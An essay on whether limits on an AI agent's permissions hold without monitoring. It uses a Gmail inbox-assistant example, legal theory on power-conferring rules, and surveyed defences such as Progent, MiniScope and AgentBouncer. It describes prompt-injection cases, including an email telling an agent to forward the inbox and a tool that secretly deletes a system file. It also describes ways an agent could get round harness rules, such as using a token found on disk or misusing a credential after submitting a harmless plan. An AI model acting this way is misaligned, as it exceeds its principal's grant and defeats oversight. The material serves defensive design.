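# Are permissions granted to AI agents enforced without external monitoring?

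## What it means to give an AI agent permission

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until the task ends or something stops it. Agents read and answer mail, edit files, run programs and buy things on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. An agent needs tools to do these things, and usually credentials for somebody's account. Giving an agent permission means giving it those tools and credentials, together with some statement of what it may do with them.

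An agent can work unmonitored for hours, so it matters whether the limits on its permission hold by themselves. Some people argue that they do, by analogy with law. A will that breaks the rules for making one is void, so those rules need no police. An agent's action outside its permission might fail in the same way, so that a payment is rejected or a file stays where it was. Whether software behaves like this depends a good deal on where in the software the permission is located, which is easiest to see by following a single action from start to finish.

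### From a request to a changed record

A user with several thousand old messages might tell an inbox assistant with access to their Gmail account to suggest deletions but not delete anything.

A language model on its own only writes text. The software around it, called the *harness*, offers it tools, carries out its requests and can refuse them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the design decisions behind harnesses, treats the model as an untrusted part of the system whose reply is "a request, not a decision".

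Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lays out the loop. The harness sends the model the user's message along with a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model answers either in ordinary prose or with a *tool call*, a structured request that the harness perform a named action with given arguments. If a call comes back, the harness runs the operation, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole thing to the model again. The cycle repeats until a reply arrives with no call in it. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, so part of the harness then sits with the model's provider.)

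Suppose the assistant tries to delete a message despite the instruction. The model only writes a few dozen characters of text, and the harness and Gmail carry out the deletion. The text names a tool, say `delete_message`, and gives the message's identifier as the argument. The harness turns this into a web request to Gmail and attaches a *credential*, a token that the service accepts as proof of authorisation. Gmail checks the token and removes the message. Google's reference page for this operation, *Method: users.messages.delete*, describes the deletion as immediate and permanent. A successful call returns an empty object, which the harness passes to the model, and the loop continues.

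*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the party that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. It treats the tool call as the point where authorisation must be decided, because a broad grant at the start of a session leaves each particular action unexamined. The user's instruction to "delete nothing" can be placed at more than one point between the user and the service.

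### Three places to put "delete nothing"

The simplest place to put a permission is in the instructions. The harness includes the user's sentence in the text it sends to the model and does nothing else with it. If the model follows the sentence, the user gets a list of suggestions. But if the model misjudges the task, or a message in the inbox contains text written to look like an instruction, the model may return a deletion call anyway. The harness has the deletion tool and a token that opens the mailbox, so it deletes the message. Only the model's compliance prevents this. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, list this arrangement under "None" in their classification of enforcement methods, because it "relies on best-effort compliance from the agent".

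A rule in the harness works differently. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic notes that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules; instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change what the program allows. If a deny rule names a whole tool, the harness removes that tool from what the model receives, so an inbox assistant could be kept from seeing that a deletion tool exists. If the rule names a pattern, such as shell commands that begin with `rm` (the Unix command for removing files), the model still sees the tool, but the harness blocks matching calls. An ask rule pauses the call until the user answers. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Operators can also add hooks, small programs that inspect each call,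 but Anthropic specifies that a hook's approval does not bypass deny and ask rules.

For the inbox, the operator would deny the agent both the tool that deletes messages and the tool that moves them to the trash. The harness would then block any deletion call before a request reached Gmail.

The limit can also be part of the credential, which the service itself checks. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) standardised the kind of token Gmail uses, so that people could let an application into their accounts without giving it their password. The application requests a specific scope of access, the account's owner approves it, and an authorisation server issues a token limited to that scope and to a set period. The server that holds the data enforces these limits by validating the token before it serves a request. A valid token does not by itself settle whether a request is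 allowed. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines whether the caller may take a particular action.

The *tool scope* of a grant is the set of tools, arguments and resources it covers. For a token, the service decides how narrowly that scope can be set. Google offers about a dozen scopes for Gmail, three of which matter here. Google's *Method: users.messages.trash* lists the ones required to move a message to the trash.

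| Scope of the token | Read messages | Move to trash | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | yes | no | no |
| Modify | yes | yes | no |
| Full mailbox | yes | yes | yes |

If an agent has a read-only token, Gmail can still reject a deletion call that the model and the harness let through. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, such a refusal should include an HTTP 403 status, the label `insufficient_scope`, and the names of the scopes the call needed. Software acting for a user should then normally request a broader token, so the user may see a request for more access, and approving it changes the permission. The standard makes authorisation optional, and a tool server that doesn't implement it may accept any call it receives.

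The read-only token suits this user because Google happens to offer a scope that matches the limit the user wanted. No Gmail scope could have expressed "delete the newsletters and leave everything else", so the harness would have had to enforce that limit, or it would have existed only in the instruction. Gmail receives the token but not the instruction. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci and Lu, describes a general form of this problem, in which a credential can record that a system may perform a class of actions but omit the purposes and conditions that came with the grant. A read-only token also prevents the assistant from carrying out the suggestions that the user accepts, so the user has to delete those messages by hand or issue a second, wider token.

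### Ability and permission

The three arrangements differ in how they affect the assistant's *ability*, meaning what it can in fact do. *Permission* is a status that an agent has when it may do something, whether or not it can. Celebi (2026), in *Can Is Not May*, argues that neither determines the other and that all four combinations occur. In the inbox example, an assistant with a full-mailbox token and an instruction to delete nothing can delete mail but may not. If the token is read-only and the user changes their mind and writes "go ahead and delete them", the assistant may delete the messages but cannot. With a read-only token and the original instruction, it can and may read mail, but it neither can nor may delete it.

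Written instructions change what the assistant is permitted to do without changing what it can do. A harness rule blocks one way of doing something, but the assistant may have others. For example, if it also has a general-purpose shell and can find the token on disk, it could write the web request to Gmail itself. A narrowly scoped token limits what every request made with it can do, whichever program sends the request.

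Norms, training and the prospect of having to answer for their actions help keep people from doing things they are able but not permitted to do. Bucci and Lu argue that automated systems need explicit controls for this, and that without them such systems operate to the limit of their abilities. This prediction could be wrong for a well-trained model, but it helps define self-enforcement. Here, a permission is self-enforcing when somebody has limited the agent's abilities beforehand so that it can do only what it is permitted to do.

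### Before, during and after the act

People and programs outside the agent can check its actions at different times. A *prior check* is a test outside the model that refuses a forbidden action before it takes effect, such as Gmail's inspection of the token or a deny rule. Observation happens while the agent works. The user might watch the calls and press Stop, or a second program might read the transcript and raise an alarm. Review comes later, such as when the user opens the log in the morning and finds that forty messages went missing at 3 a.m.

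How much review can achieve depends on whether the act can be reversed. If the assistant moved the forty messages to the trash, the user can restore them. If it deleted them permanently, the log shows what happened and may help the user set a better limit next time, but the messages are lost. Observation is less limited, but it can also come too late to save the messages, because one deletion call takes far less time than a person needs to press the button.

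Some arrangements belong under more than one of these headings. An ask rule in the harness is a prior check, because the call waits, but a person decides the outcome by judging the proposed act. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges actions in the user's place, though a call that matches an ask rule still goes to the user. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish two questions for any permission system: what the agent can touch, and when it must ask. A token limits what the agent can touch by comparing a request with a fixed list, but asking requires a person or a model to respond. Joshi sorts an agent's stretches of work into "watched" and "unwatched", depending on whether a person is there to answer. In an unwatched stretch, an approval request gets no answer, so the harness has to treat silence as either a yes or a no.

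### Two meanings of "without external monitoring"

External monitoring here means that a person or system outside the agent observes its conduct and can judge and respond to it. Gmail's token check responds to each request, so it could loosely be called monitoring, but it doesn't judge the assistant's conduct. It would refuse a deletion whether the user badly wanted it or had forbidden it.

Whether permissions hold without external monitoring can mean two things. The first is whether they hold with no outside check at all. If the inbox assistant has a full-mailbox token, no rules in its harness and one sentence of instruction, everything depends on whether the model follows that instruction. The second is whether fixed checks are enough when nobody is watching and judging, as when the read-only token and the deny rules stay in force overnight while the user sleeps and no classifier monitors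 the assistant. The answers may well differ. Whether a model follows an instruction is a question about its behavior, which people can measure and which may change from one model to the next. Whether fixed checks are adequate depends mostly on how engineers build them and on whether the limits they set match what the principal wanted.

The claim that permissions enforce themselves is strongest when it is read as allowing fixed checks. Suppose every effect an agent can have on the world passes through a check outside the model, and the check allows only what the principal granted. Then no act outside the grant takes effect, whatever the model has concluded or a stranger's email has put into its context, so there would be no breach for a monitor to catch or a penalty to deter.

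*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets out three formal rules for the authority of coding agents. First, deterministic code fixes the agent's authority before any file content or tool output is available that could tamper with it. Second, an agent may pass authority to a sub-agent only in a narrower form. Third, a tool runs only when the agent holds an authority that matches the tool's type of effect and allows the call's arguments. Hostile text can still influence which calls the model proposes, but it "cannot expand the task-wide authority", and the system refuses any call outside that authority.

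In legal scholarship, *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar idea, a public registry that ties limits to each agent's cryptographic key. For example, an agent might be allowed to commit its company to obligations of up to $10,000, in one market, until a given date. The other party to a deal would look up the limits before agreeing, and a transaction beyond them would "simply fail to verify", much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit.

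If permissions are enforced without external monitoring, almost all the work of limiting an agent happens during setup. The inbox user chooses an access token, perhaps adds a rule or two, and leaves the agent to run unattended. This would be very useful, because an assistant saves little time if a person has to read its every step. If the claim is wrong, or holds only under conditions that many deployments don't meet, someone has to supervise the agents or accept the risk of what they do. The user most at risk is one who has heard that permissions enforce themselves, has typed "delete nothing" into the instructions, and has given the assistant a token for the full mailbox.

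## Rules that confer powers in law, and why they carry no penalty

The example of a legal will, used to argue that an agent's permissions hold without anyone policing them, comes from legal philosophy. In the nineteenth century, John Austin described laws as commands that a sovereign backs with threats. In *The Variety of Laws*, the third chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that this was a reasonable first approximation of criminal law but a poor account of much other law.

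A law against assault imposes a *duty* on people whatever they want, and the threat of punishment gives them a further reason to comply. By contrast, section 9 of England's Wills Act 1837 requires two witnesses for a will, but nobody has to make a will, and someone who makes one with a single witness commits no offence and breaches no duty. The document is a *nullity*, which means that it has no legal effect because it fails a condition that the rule sets. Hart calls rules of this kind power-conferring. A *power* is the capacity to change legal relations by an act that the rules recognise, such as by making a will that leaves one's house to a friend.

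Some conditions on the power concern the person, who must be a sane adult. Others concern the form of the act or the kinds of arrangement it can set up. Officials hold powers under similar rules, such as statutes that let a county court try certain land disputes or let a council make by-laws. Hart points out that it sounds odd to speak of obeying such rules. When a bill passes, members have neither obeyed nor disobeyed the rule that requires a majority, whichever way they voted. In *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* (2023), Kramer explains that a power-conferring rule makes demands only on someone who wants to use the power, whereas a motorist must not drive the wrong way down a one-way street, however much they would like to.

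### Whether nullity is a punishment

One could defend Austin's theory by treating nullity as a mild punishment. On this view, people find two witnesses for a will because they fear it would otherwise be invalid, much as they refrain from stealing because they fear prison.

Hart replies that nullity isn't always bad for the person who failed to meet the condition. A seventeen-year-old sued by a trader over a contract may be delighted to learn that it doesn't bind them, and a judge may not care whether an order is valid. Hart puts more weight on what the rules are for. Legislators punish assault because they want less of it, but they don't want to stop friends from making informal promises. Courts just don't enforce promises that lack the proper form. Similarly, the scoring rules of football don't exist to eliminate every move except kicking goals.

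Kramer thinks that Hart overstated the difference between nullity and a penalty. The law makes contracts void or unenforceable when one party is too young or not of sound mind, partly to discourage others from exploiting such people. For someone who makes a living from that exploitation, nullity works much like a penalty. The correction seems right, but it barely weakens Hart's argument, which only requires that many conditions on powers aren't meant to deter anyone.

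Hart also argues, without relying on the purposes of rules, that nullity is part of a power-conferring rule itself, whereas punishment is something legislators add to a duty. If the punishment for assault were removed, the rule "Do not assault people" would remain, and people could still understand it, follow it and criticise each other for breaking it. But without nullity, a will with one witness or none would be just as good as a will with two, so there would be no rule that a valid will needs two witnesses. Likewise, football would have no scoring rule if a ball that missed the goal counted as a goal.

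Kramer considers this the better of Hart's two main arguments. He adds that duties no court could ever enforce can still guide conduct, but a power with no conditions on its exercise would be empty. If Hart and Kramer are right, a legislature that sets conditions for wills has no need to threaten people who fail to meet them, because when a will fails, the property goes where it would have gone without that will.

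### Kelsen's instructions to officials

In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen wrote that morality only requires people not to kill, whereas law forbids murder by providing that a designated person shall apply coercion to the murderer. Hart takes this to mean that the only complete laws are instructions to officials to apply sanctions when certain conditions hold.

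The requirement of two witnesses then becomes one condition in a longer instruction. If a will leaves money to a niece, two witnesses signed it, and the executor (the person responsible for carrying it out) refuses to pay her, a court must sanction the executor. The rule about wills is only a fragment of this rule about sanctions. Kramer traces a milder version of this view to Jeremy Bentham. It keeps the ban on theft as a complete law addressed to citizens and treats only power-conferring rules as fragments.

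Hart objects that this restatement hides how people use the rules, though he doesn't claim it is illogical. Lawmakers expect citizens to learn the criminal law and apply it to themselves without an official directing them, and courts step in when that fails. A fine and a tax can both direct an official to collect the same sum, but only the fine marks the conduct as something people should not do. A theorist could also rewrite every rule of cricket as an instruction to the umpire or the scorer, but that would leave out the players, who use the rules to decide what to do next. The restatement distorts power-conferring rules most. A person who makes a will or signs a contract is using the rules to arrange their own affairs, and Hart compares such a person to a "private legislator".

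Hart's account seems to explain better what the rules are for, but Kelsen's has the practical merit of identifying the people whose conduct makes a will effective. The niece gets her money because an executor pays, and the executor has reason to pay because a court will act if they don't. A void will has no effect only if the same people treat it as void.

### Who refuses the defective will

Suppose a man's will leaves all his savings to his nephew but is void because only one witness signed it. If a careless bank clerk pays out anyway, the nephew has the money, and the rest of the family have to discover the payment, go to court and recover a sum he may already have spent. The will's nullity does not prevent the payment, because in practice nullity consists of a registrar declining to approve the will, a bank declining to pay on it and a court declining to enforce it.

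Diver's *Legal Powers*, a reference entry that compares legal powers with what computer systems let people do, says that people may go on acting as if a void act were valid until somebody contests it. Other defective acts are only *voidable*, so they have legal effect until a court cancels them.

The law sometimes deliberately gives effect to an act that exceeds the actor's legal power. In Hart's example, an English statute of 1959 let county courts try actions to recover land with an annual value of up to £100. If a county court judge made an order about more valuable land, the order exceeded the court's power, but it still bound the parties, and officials would enforce it until a higher court set it aside. Hart argues that the law does this because public order would suffer if people could decide for themselves which court orders to ignore. The same explanation fits many other official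 acts, whose defects matter only once someone with authority has declared them.

According to Kramer, for people to accept a power-conferring rule, they must generally be disposed to recognise the effects of an act that meets its conditions, and to recognise that an act that doesn't meet them has no effect. They must also be willing to correct others who get this wrong and to accept correction themselves. Recognition here includes acting accordingly. A bank clerk who knows that a will is void but pays out under it anyway has failed to treat the rule as a rule.

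This takes a good deal of human cooperation, but little of it resembles policing. Someone examines a will when a beneficiary tries to use it, not while it is being written, and those who examine it often have their own reasons to be careful. A bank that pays the wrong person may have to pay again, and disinherited relatives read wills closely. The arrangement takes little effort partly because a will can take effect in only a few places, so a few institutions can catch most invalid wills. A service that checks an agent's token when a request arrives has some of the same advantages.

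The law does use penalties when people set out to deceive the institutions. An honest mistake about witnesses needs no penalty, but if the nephew forges a second signature, the will may get past the registrar, the bank and the court, whose checks make nullity work. The law therefore makes forgery a crime. Hart allows for such additions. A legislature could forbid a judge, under penalty, to exceed the court's jurisdiction, and it could punish unqualified people who take part in the court's proceedings. Hart insists only that these duties are separate from the rules that confer the power.

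### Hohfeld's vocabulary

The words "permission" and "right" can each cover several different legal relations. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld thought that lawyers' loose use of "right" led them into bad arguments, and in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919) he replaced it with eight terms. Schlag (2015), in *How to Do Things with Hohfeld*, explains that Hohfeld gave these terms meaning through their relations to one another instead of defining them one by one. Each has a *correlative*, the position that the other party must hold, and an *opposite*, which the same person cannot hold about the same act.

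Four of Hohfeld's terms concern conduct. If Ann owns a field, she has a right that Ben stay off it, and Ben has a duty to stay off. Ann also has what he calls a *privilege* of walking there, meaning she has no duty to keep away, so Ben has "no-right" that she keep away. Permission, as distinct from ability, is closest to a Hohfeldian privilege.

The other four concern changes to legal relations. Hohfeld's examples include a sheriff who holds a court's writ to sell a debtor's land.

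| Position | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One party can change the other's legal position | The sheriff can sell the debtor's land |
| Liability | The other party can change one's legal position | The debtor can lose the land through the sheriff's sale |
| Disability | One party cannot change the other's legal position | A neighbour has no power to sell the land |
| Immunity | The other party cannot change one's legal position | The owner keeps the land whatever the neighbour signs |

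Power and liability are correlatives, as are immunity and disability. A liability in this sense may be welcome, as in Kramer's example of someone who is liable to receive a gift from a rich and generous cousin. Neil MacCormick had argued that the rule about promises really imposes an obligation, on the condition that one has promised. Kramer replies that a person who hasn't promised anything has no obligation yet, only a liability to acquire one.

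In Hohfeld's terms, the inbox user in the earlier example, who tells the assistant to delete nothing, has something like a claim that the assistant not delete messages. The user would be better off with something like an immunity, so that nothing the assistant does can remove a message. These are only analogies, since the assistant is not a party to any legal relation.

Hohfeld's notion of power is so broad that, as Kramer points out, even a lawbreaker exercises powers under it, because a crime changes the criminal's legal position and gives the police new powers. Reidhav and Lindahl (2017), in *Legal Power*, propose a narrower notion, on which a person exercises a legal power only where showing an intention to achieve the legal effect is essential to achieving it. Making a will meets this test, but theft does not, because a thief becomes liable to arrest without having to express any wish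 to be. Hart's usage is closer to the narrow notion. The comparison with AI agents also needs the narrow notion, because the broad one counts theft as an exercise of power, and theft is a standard example of something that needs policing.

### Power, permission and practical possibility

Hohfeld considers a landowner who has promised one person not to sell to another. The landowner can physically sign the deed and has the legal power to transfer the land, but has no privilege to do so in relation to the person who received the promise. If the landowner signs, the buyer gets the land, and the landowner has broken a duty.

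In 1996, the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot published a formal theory of "institutionalised power" that developed this separation. They meant it to cover organisations of all kinds as well as legal systems. On their account, someone has a power when, within some institution, their act *counts as* another act. In *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich give the example of a university department where a secretary's signature counts as the employer's.

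Whether the signature counts, whether the secretary is allowed to sign, and whether the secretary is physically able to sign are separate questions. If the employer says to sign nothing this week but leaves the department's rule in place, an order the secretary signs anyway is still valid, though the secretary is in trouble for signing it. A secretary who has lost the office key has the power and the permission to sign the form but can't do so for the moment. A visitor who wanders in and finds the form can sign it, but the signature will count only as the visitor's own.

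Sileno and colleagues take their main example from the canon law of the Catholic Church. A man who leaves the priesthood keeps the sacramental powers he received at ordination, but he is no longer allowed to use them. The Vatican's 1994 directory for priests, which *Ordination, Canon Law and Pneumatology* cites, describes the mark of ordination as permanent. If a former priest celebrates Mass, he breaks the Church's rule, but the Church still regards the sacrament as valid. It therefore can't deter him by treating the sacrament as void, and can rely only on his sense of duty and whatever discipline it can still impose.

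Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, takes up a passage in which the logician David Makinson distinguishes permission from legal power by what happens when each is missing. Someone who acts without permission has to expect a sanction, while someone who acts without legal power has not done the thing at all. The contrast is a little too simple, because a court order made without power can stand until a higher court quashes it, but it shows why the two limits need different kinds of enforcement.

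Sileno and colleagues observe that access-control software generally treats a user who lacks permission for an action as also lacking the power to perform it. In the MySQL database system, for example, an administrator grants a "privilege", and the software refuses users who don't have it. The comparison with legal powers is attractive because an act without permission has no effect in such a system. But permission and power match only as far as the system controls what happens. Sileno and colleagues give the example of digital markets, where software checks each transaction beforehand but traders can still combine transactions into a fraudulent scheme. The infrastructure makes such schemes possible even though the rules prohibit them, and people mostly recognise them afterwards.

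### The analogy as an argument

With these distinctions in place, the claim that an AI agent's permissions enforce themselves can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules that confer powers need no policing, because an act outside the power has no effect.
2. A tool scope is a rule that confers a power.
3. Therefore, a tool scope needs no policing.

The conclusion follows if "power", "effect" and "policing" keep the same meaning throughout.

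The premise that power-conferring rules need no policing is more plausible on some meanings of "policing" than on others. If policing means punishing people who fail to meet the conditions, Hart's argument supports the premise well. If it means any involvement by outsiders, the premise is false for wills, because registrars, banks and courts have to refuse invalid ones. On a reading between these two, nobody needs to supervise the person who holds the power, provided that somebody reliable examines the act wherever it would take effect. The examination must then come before any harm that a later ruling couldn't undo, and the people or systems that carry it out must be hard to fool.

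A tool scope confers a power only if it determines whether an act takes effect, not merely whether the agent is allowed to perform it. Gmail's read-only token is a good candidate, since a deletion request made with it leaves the message in place. A sentence in the agent's instructions is a poor one, because if an assistant with a full-mailbox token ignores "delete nothing", its deletion still takes effect, like the former priest's forbidden act.

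A tool scope may not confer a power in Hart's sense, because Hart's powers change legal relations and deleting an email changes a database. Diver doubts that the "powers" designers build into computer systems are legal powers, because legal powers come from legal rules and remain open to challenge in court. Legal powers also presuppose a holder with legal capacity, which an AI agent lacks. Arthur Corbin, an early Hohfeld enthusiast, warned in a passage Schlag quotes that defining a power doesn't establish whether one exists in a given case. A defender of the analogy can make the weaker claim that a tool scope works *like* a power-conferring rule, but must then show that the scope shares the feature that matters, which is that failure is built into the rule.

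Hart's test of removing the consequence has a mixed result for tool scopes. Suppose Gmail stopped refusing deletion requests made with a read-only token. The scope would no longer exist as a technical limit, just as the witness rule disappears without nullity. But the user who approved "read-only" access would still have reason to complain if the assistant deleted something, and a well-behaved assistant could still treat the label as a standard. So a tool scope seems partly to limit what takes effect and partly to state what the agent should not do. The legal argument against penalties applies to the first function, but for the second, a defender would need evidence about how agents behave when nothing refuses their requests.

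The argument also works only if "policing" means the same thing for wills and for tool scopes. A defender who doesn't count a registrar's refusal as policing can say the same of Gmail's refusal, but the conclusion is then that nobody has to watch or punish the agent *as long as every act outside the scope is refused in this way*. Even then, the conclusion covers only acts outside the scope. A token check does nothing about a request within the scope that the user didn't want, just as nullity does nothing about a valid will that the testator would have regretted.

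## Checks that refuse an action before it takes effect

The legal argument applies to a tool scope only if something refuses every act outside that scope. Long before language models could call tools, researchers studying *normative multi-agent systems*, in which software agents interact under explicit rules, asked how to achieve this and when to accept something weaker.

### Regimentation and enforcement

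*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) distinguishes two ways of giving a rule effect: *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible, and *enforcement*, in which an institution detects violations and reacts to them. Security engineers use "enforce" for both, so a reader can't tell from the word alone which one a product offers.

A chess program regiments the rules by accepting only legal moves, so a player cannot move a rook diagonally. On a physical board the player can, and a referee has to notice and order the player to retract the move. Grossi and colleagues also consider an automatic referee that catches every illegal move. Unlike on the computer, a player might still make an illegal move to distract an opponent or because the gain outweighed the penalty, and even a guaranteed penalty deters only an agent that minds it.

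Enforcement also takes more rules. Suppose a transplant organisation may not use racial data to allocate organs. A second rule tells inspectors to make random checks every two months, and a third imposes a fine on the hospital. Inspectors can neglect their duties too, so another layer of rules may have to deal with them. Grossi and colleagues write the general relation as

Implement(*S*) = Enforce(*S* \ Regiment(*S*))

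where *S* is the set of rules and the backslash takes away those that the designers have regimented. If they have regimented all of *S*, nothing remains to enforce. This supports the claim that permissions can do without a monitor, on condition that regimentation covers every rule that matters. According to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), regimenting all actions is often difficult or impossible.

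Early systems of this kind paired each agent with a program called a governor, which let through only permitted actions. In *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, Criado, Argente and colleagues call this mediation and describe institutions where only interactions that follow the conventions have any consequence. This is very close to legal nullity. A refused tool call is still a request, and a will with only one witness is still a piece of paper, but neither takes effect. Alarms and account suspensions resemble nullity less closely because they come after the act has taken effect.

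A refused call resembles nullity in function, but in the terms of *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026), nullity limits institutional power and a refused call limits ability. This makes the refusal stronger in one respect. A careless clerk can pay out on a void will, but when Gmail refuses a deletion, the message is still in the mailbox.

Criado and colleagues use "self-enforced" in another sense, for norms that agents uphold by observing and sanctioning themselves. A model that follows its written instructions is closer to that description than a token check is.

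### Leaving a tool off the list

The simplest way to block an action such as deletion in advance is to leave its tool out when configuring the agent, before the model writes anything. At run time, the harness only has to check that the name in each call matches a tool it offers. The model usually receives no refusal, because it has no deletion tool to call. If it makes up a name for one anyway, the harness has no operation to run.

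Checking only which tool an agent uses is a coarse test, because a tool that can send a reply to a colleague can also send the whole inbox to a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence in which a language model picked the tools a task needed and removed the rest. This defence stopped fewer attacks and caused more legitimate tasks to fail than rules that also checked the arguments passed to each tool. Some tasks became impossible when a tool was removed, and an attacker could freely use any tool that remained.

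*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that the frameworks it examined control which tools an agent gets but do not, by default, authorise individual calls. Many developers may therefore have only the check on which tools an agent gets.

### Rules about names and arguments

Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, checks every call against a list of rules. In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack. One of those emails contains a *prompt injection*, text planted in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. The planted text is an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address.

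By that point the policy contains four rules that allow calls. One lets the agent read emails only if it asks for the latest twenty, and another lets it send Slack messages only to the user's own handle. Ordinary code compares the tool's name and arguments with each rule, checking rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. No rule covers sending email, so Progent blocks the forwarding call. The model receives a message instead of a result, with the reason for the block, a suggestion to "try other tools or arguments", and the user's task repeated. Operators can choose to stop the agent or ask the user instead.

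Hardly anyone would write such rules by hand for each task. In Progent a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more, such as the user's Slack handle. This seems to put a persuadable model back in charge of the check. To prevent that, Progent compares each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, an update takes effect automatically only when

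*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, makes the comparison. Only 6% of updates in the tests were expansions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with injections planted in the data. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent did about as well at its legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent was set to approve every expansion, as a careless user might, so these results reflect how well a language model (GPT-4o) wrote the rules, not the effect of the subset test. When Shi and colleagues froze the first policy, 2.5% of AgentDojo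 attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, none did.

Commercial platforms sell the same kind of check. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud business, places it in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway refuses calls by default, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. A clinic could, for instance, let staff reschedule appointments only for their own patients. AWS advises customers to start in a mode that records which calls the rules would have refused but lets them through, so the gateway blocks nothing under those rules until someone switches it out of that mode.

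*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, rather than asking a model to write rules. It ranks these scopes, placing one above another if it allows everything the other does and more. Each scope has a weight that increases with the number of operations it allows. When the agent submits a plan, a solver finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers the planned calls. The user approves any new scope once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope then checks each call against the approved scopes and returns an "insufficient permission" response to any call outside them. This process added 1–6% to running time.

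In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the user gets a request for full access to Gmail, which is more than they expected to grant. The user declines, which prevents the deletion but also ends the task, so the reply isn't sent.

The set of scopes that a system scores as minimal is not always the only reasonable one. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the ranking. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. "Least privilege" in such a system depends partly on how the designer chose to score scopes.

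### Credentials that a service refuses

MiniScope holds the user's real credentials and does not share them with the agent. The agent gets a session token that works only for sending calls to MiniScope, which attaches the real credential after a call passes its checks. Zhu and colleagues note that otherwise an agent could submit a harmless plan, receive the credential and then use it for something else.

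When an agent uses a scoped credential, such as the read-only Gmail token, the service checks whether the credential permits the request, whichever program sends it. If the service refuses, the harness receives an error, such as the `insufficient_scope` error described earlier, and normally passes it to the model as the result of the call.

A service can also apply the user's own rights, provided it knows who the user is. AWS warns against forwarding calls without the user's identity, because the service then applies the agent's permissions instead of the user's. A junior employee could then use a broadly authorised agent to open records they aren't allowed to open themselves. This is a version of the confused deputy problem.

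### System calls that never reach the kernel

Coding agents run programs, and a program may do things that don't appear in the tool call. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool called `validate_patch` that checks whether a code change is well formed but also silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call and its output both look harmless, so a rule that checks only names and arguments would not block the call.

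To delete a file, a program has to send a request, known as a *system call*, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentBouncer intercepts system calls before the kernel carries them out, and intercepts network requests in a similar way. It uses a preset list to decide common cases, such as running trusted system programs. If neither the list nor an earlier decision covers a request, AgentBouncer sends it to a language model that Joos and Pradel call the arbiter. The arbiter reads the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call, then judges how necessary and how safe the request is.

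If the check refuses an action, the program gets an ordinary permission error and may carry on with the rest of its work. The harness then reports the denial to the model in a note added to the tool's output. In the `validate_patch` case, only the deletion fails, and the agent goes on to finish its task. Joos and Pradel ran the same attack against a defence that watches events as they happen. That defence correctly flagged the deletion and killed the program, but only after the file was gone.

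Across 340 attacks, AgentBouncer cut the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. Legitimate work didn't suffer, since the agent solved 72.94% of its programming tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent to each task. Its arbiter also judges the agent's conduct in context, so AgentBouncer is external monitoring as well as a check before the action, and its results are only weak evidence of how well fixed checks work alone.

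A fixed rule at the same level, such as a file permission that stops the agent's account from changing system files, works without an arbiter. That permission would have protected the file in this example. Joos and Pradel doubt that fixed rules suit programming work, because the work is too varied to predict. The rule-based defence in their comparison missed the `validate_patch` attack and refused seven harmless calls in the same run.

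### Effective authority

An action that has to pass several checks goes through only if it passes all of them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's *effective authority* as the set of pairs of operations and resources that it can cause the system around it to perform. For a single route from the model to a service, this is

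*E* = *C* ∩ *H* ∩ *U*

where *C* contains the pairs that the credential's scope covers, *H* those that the harness rules let through, and *U* those that the user's own account may perform. Adding a check on a route can shrink *E* but never enlarge it.

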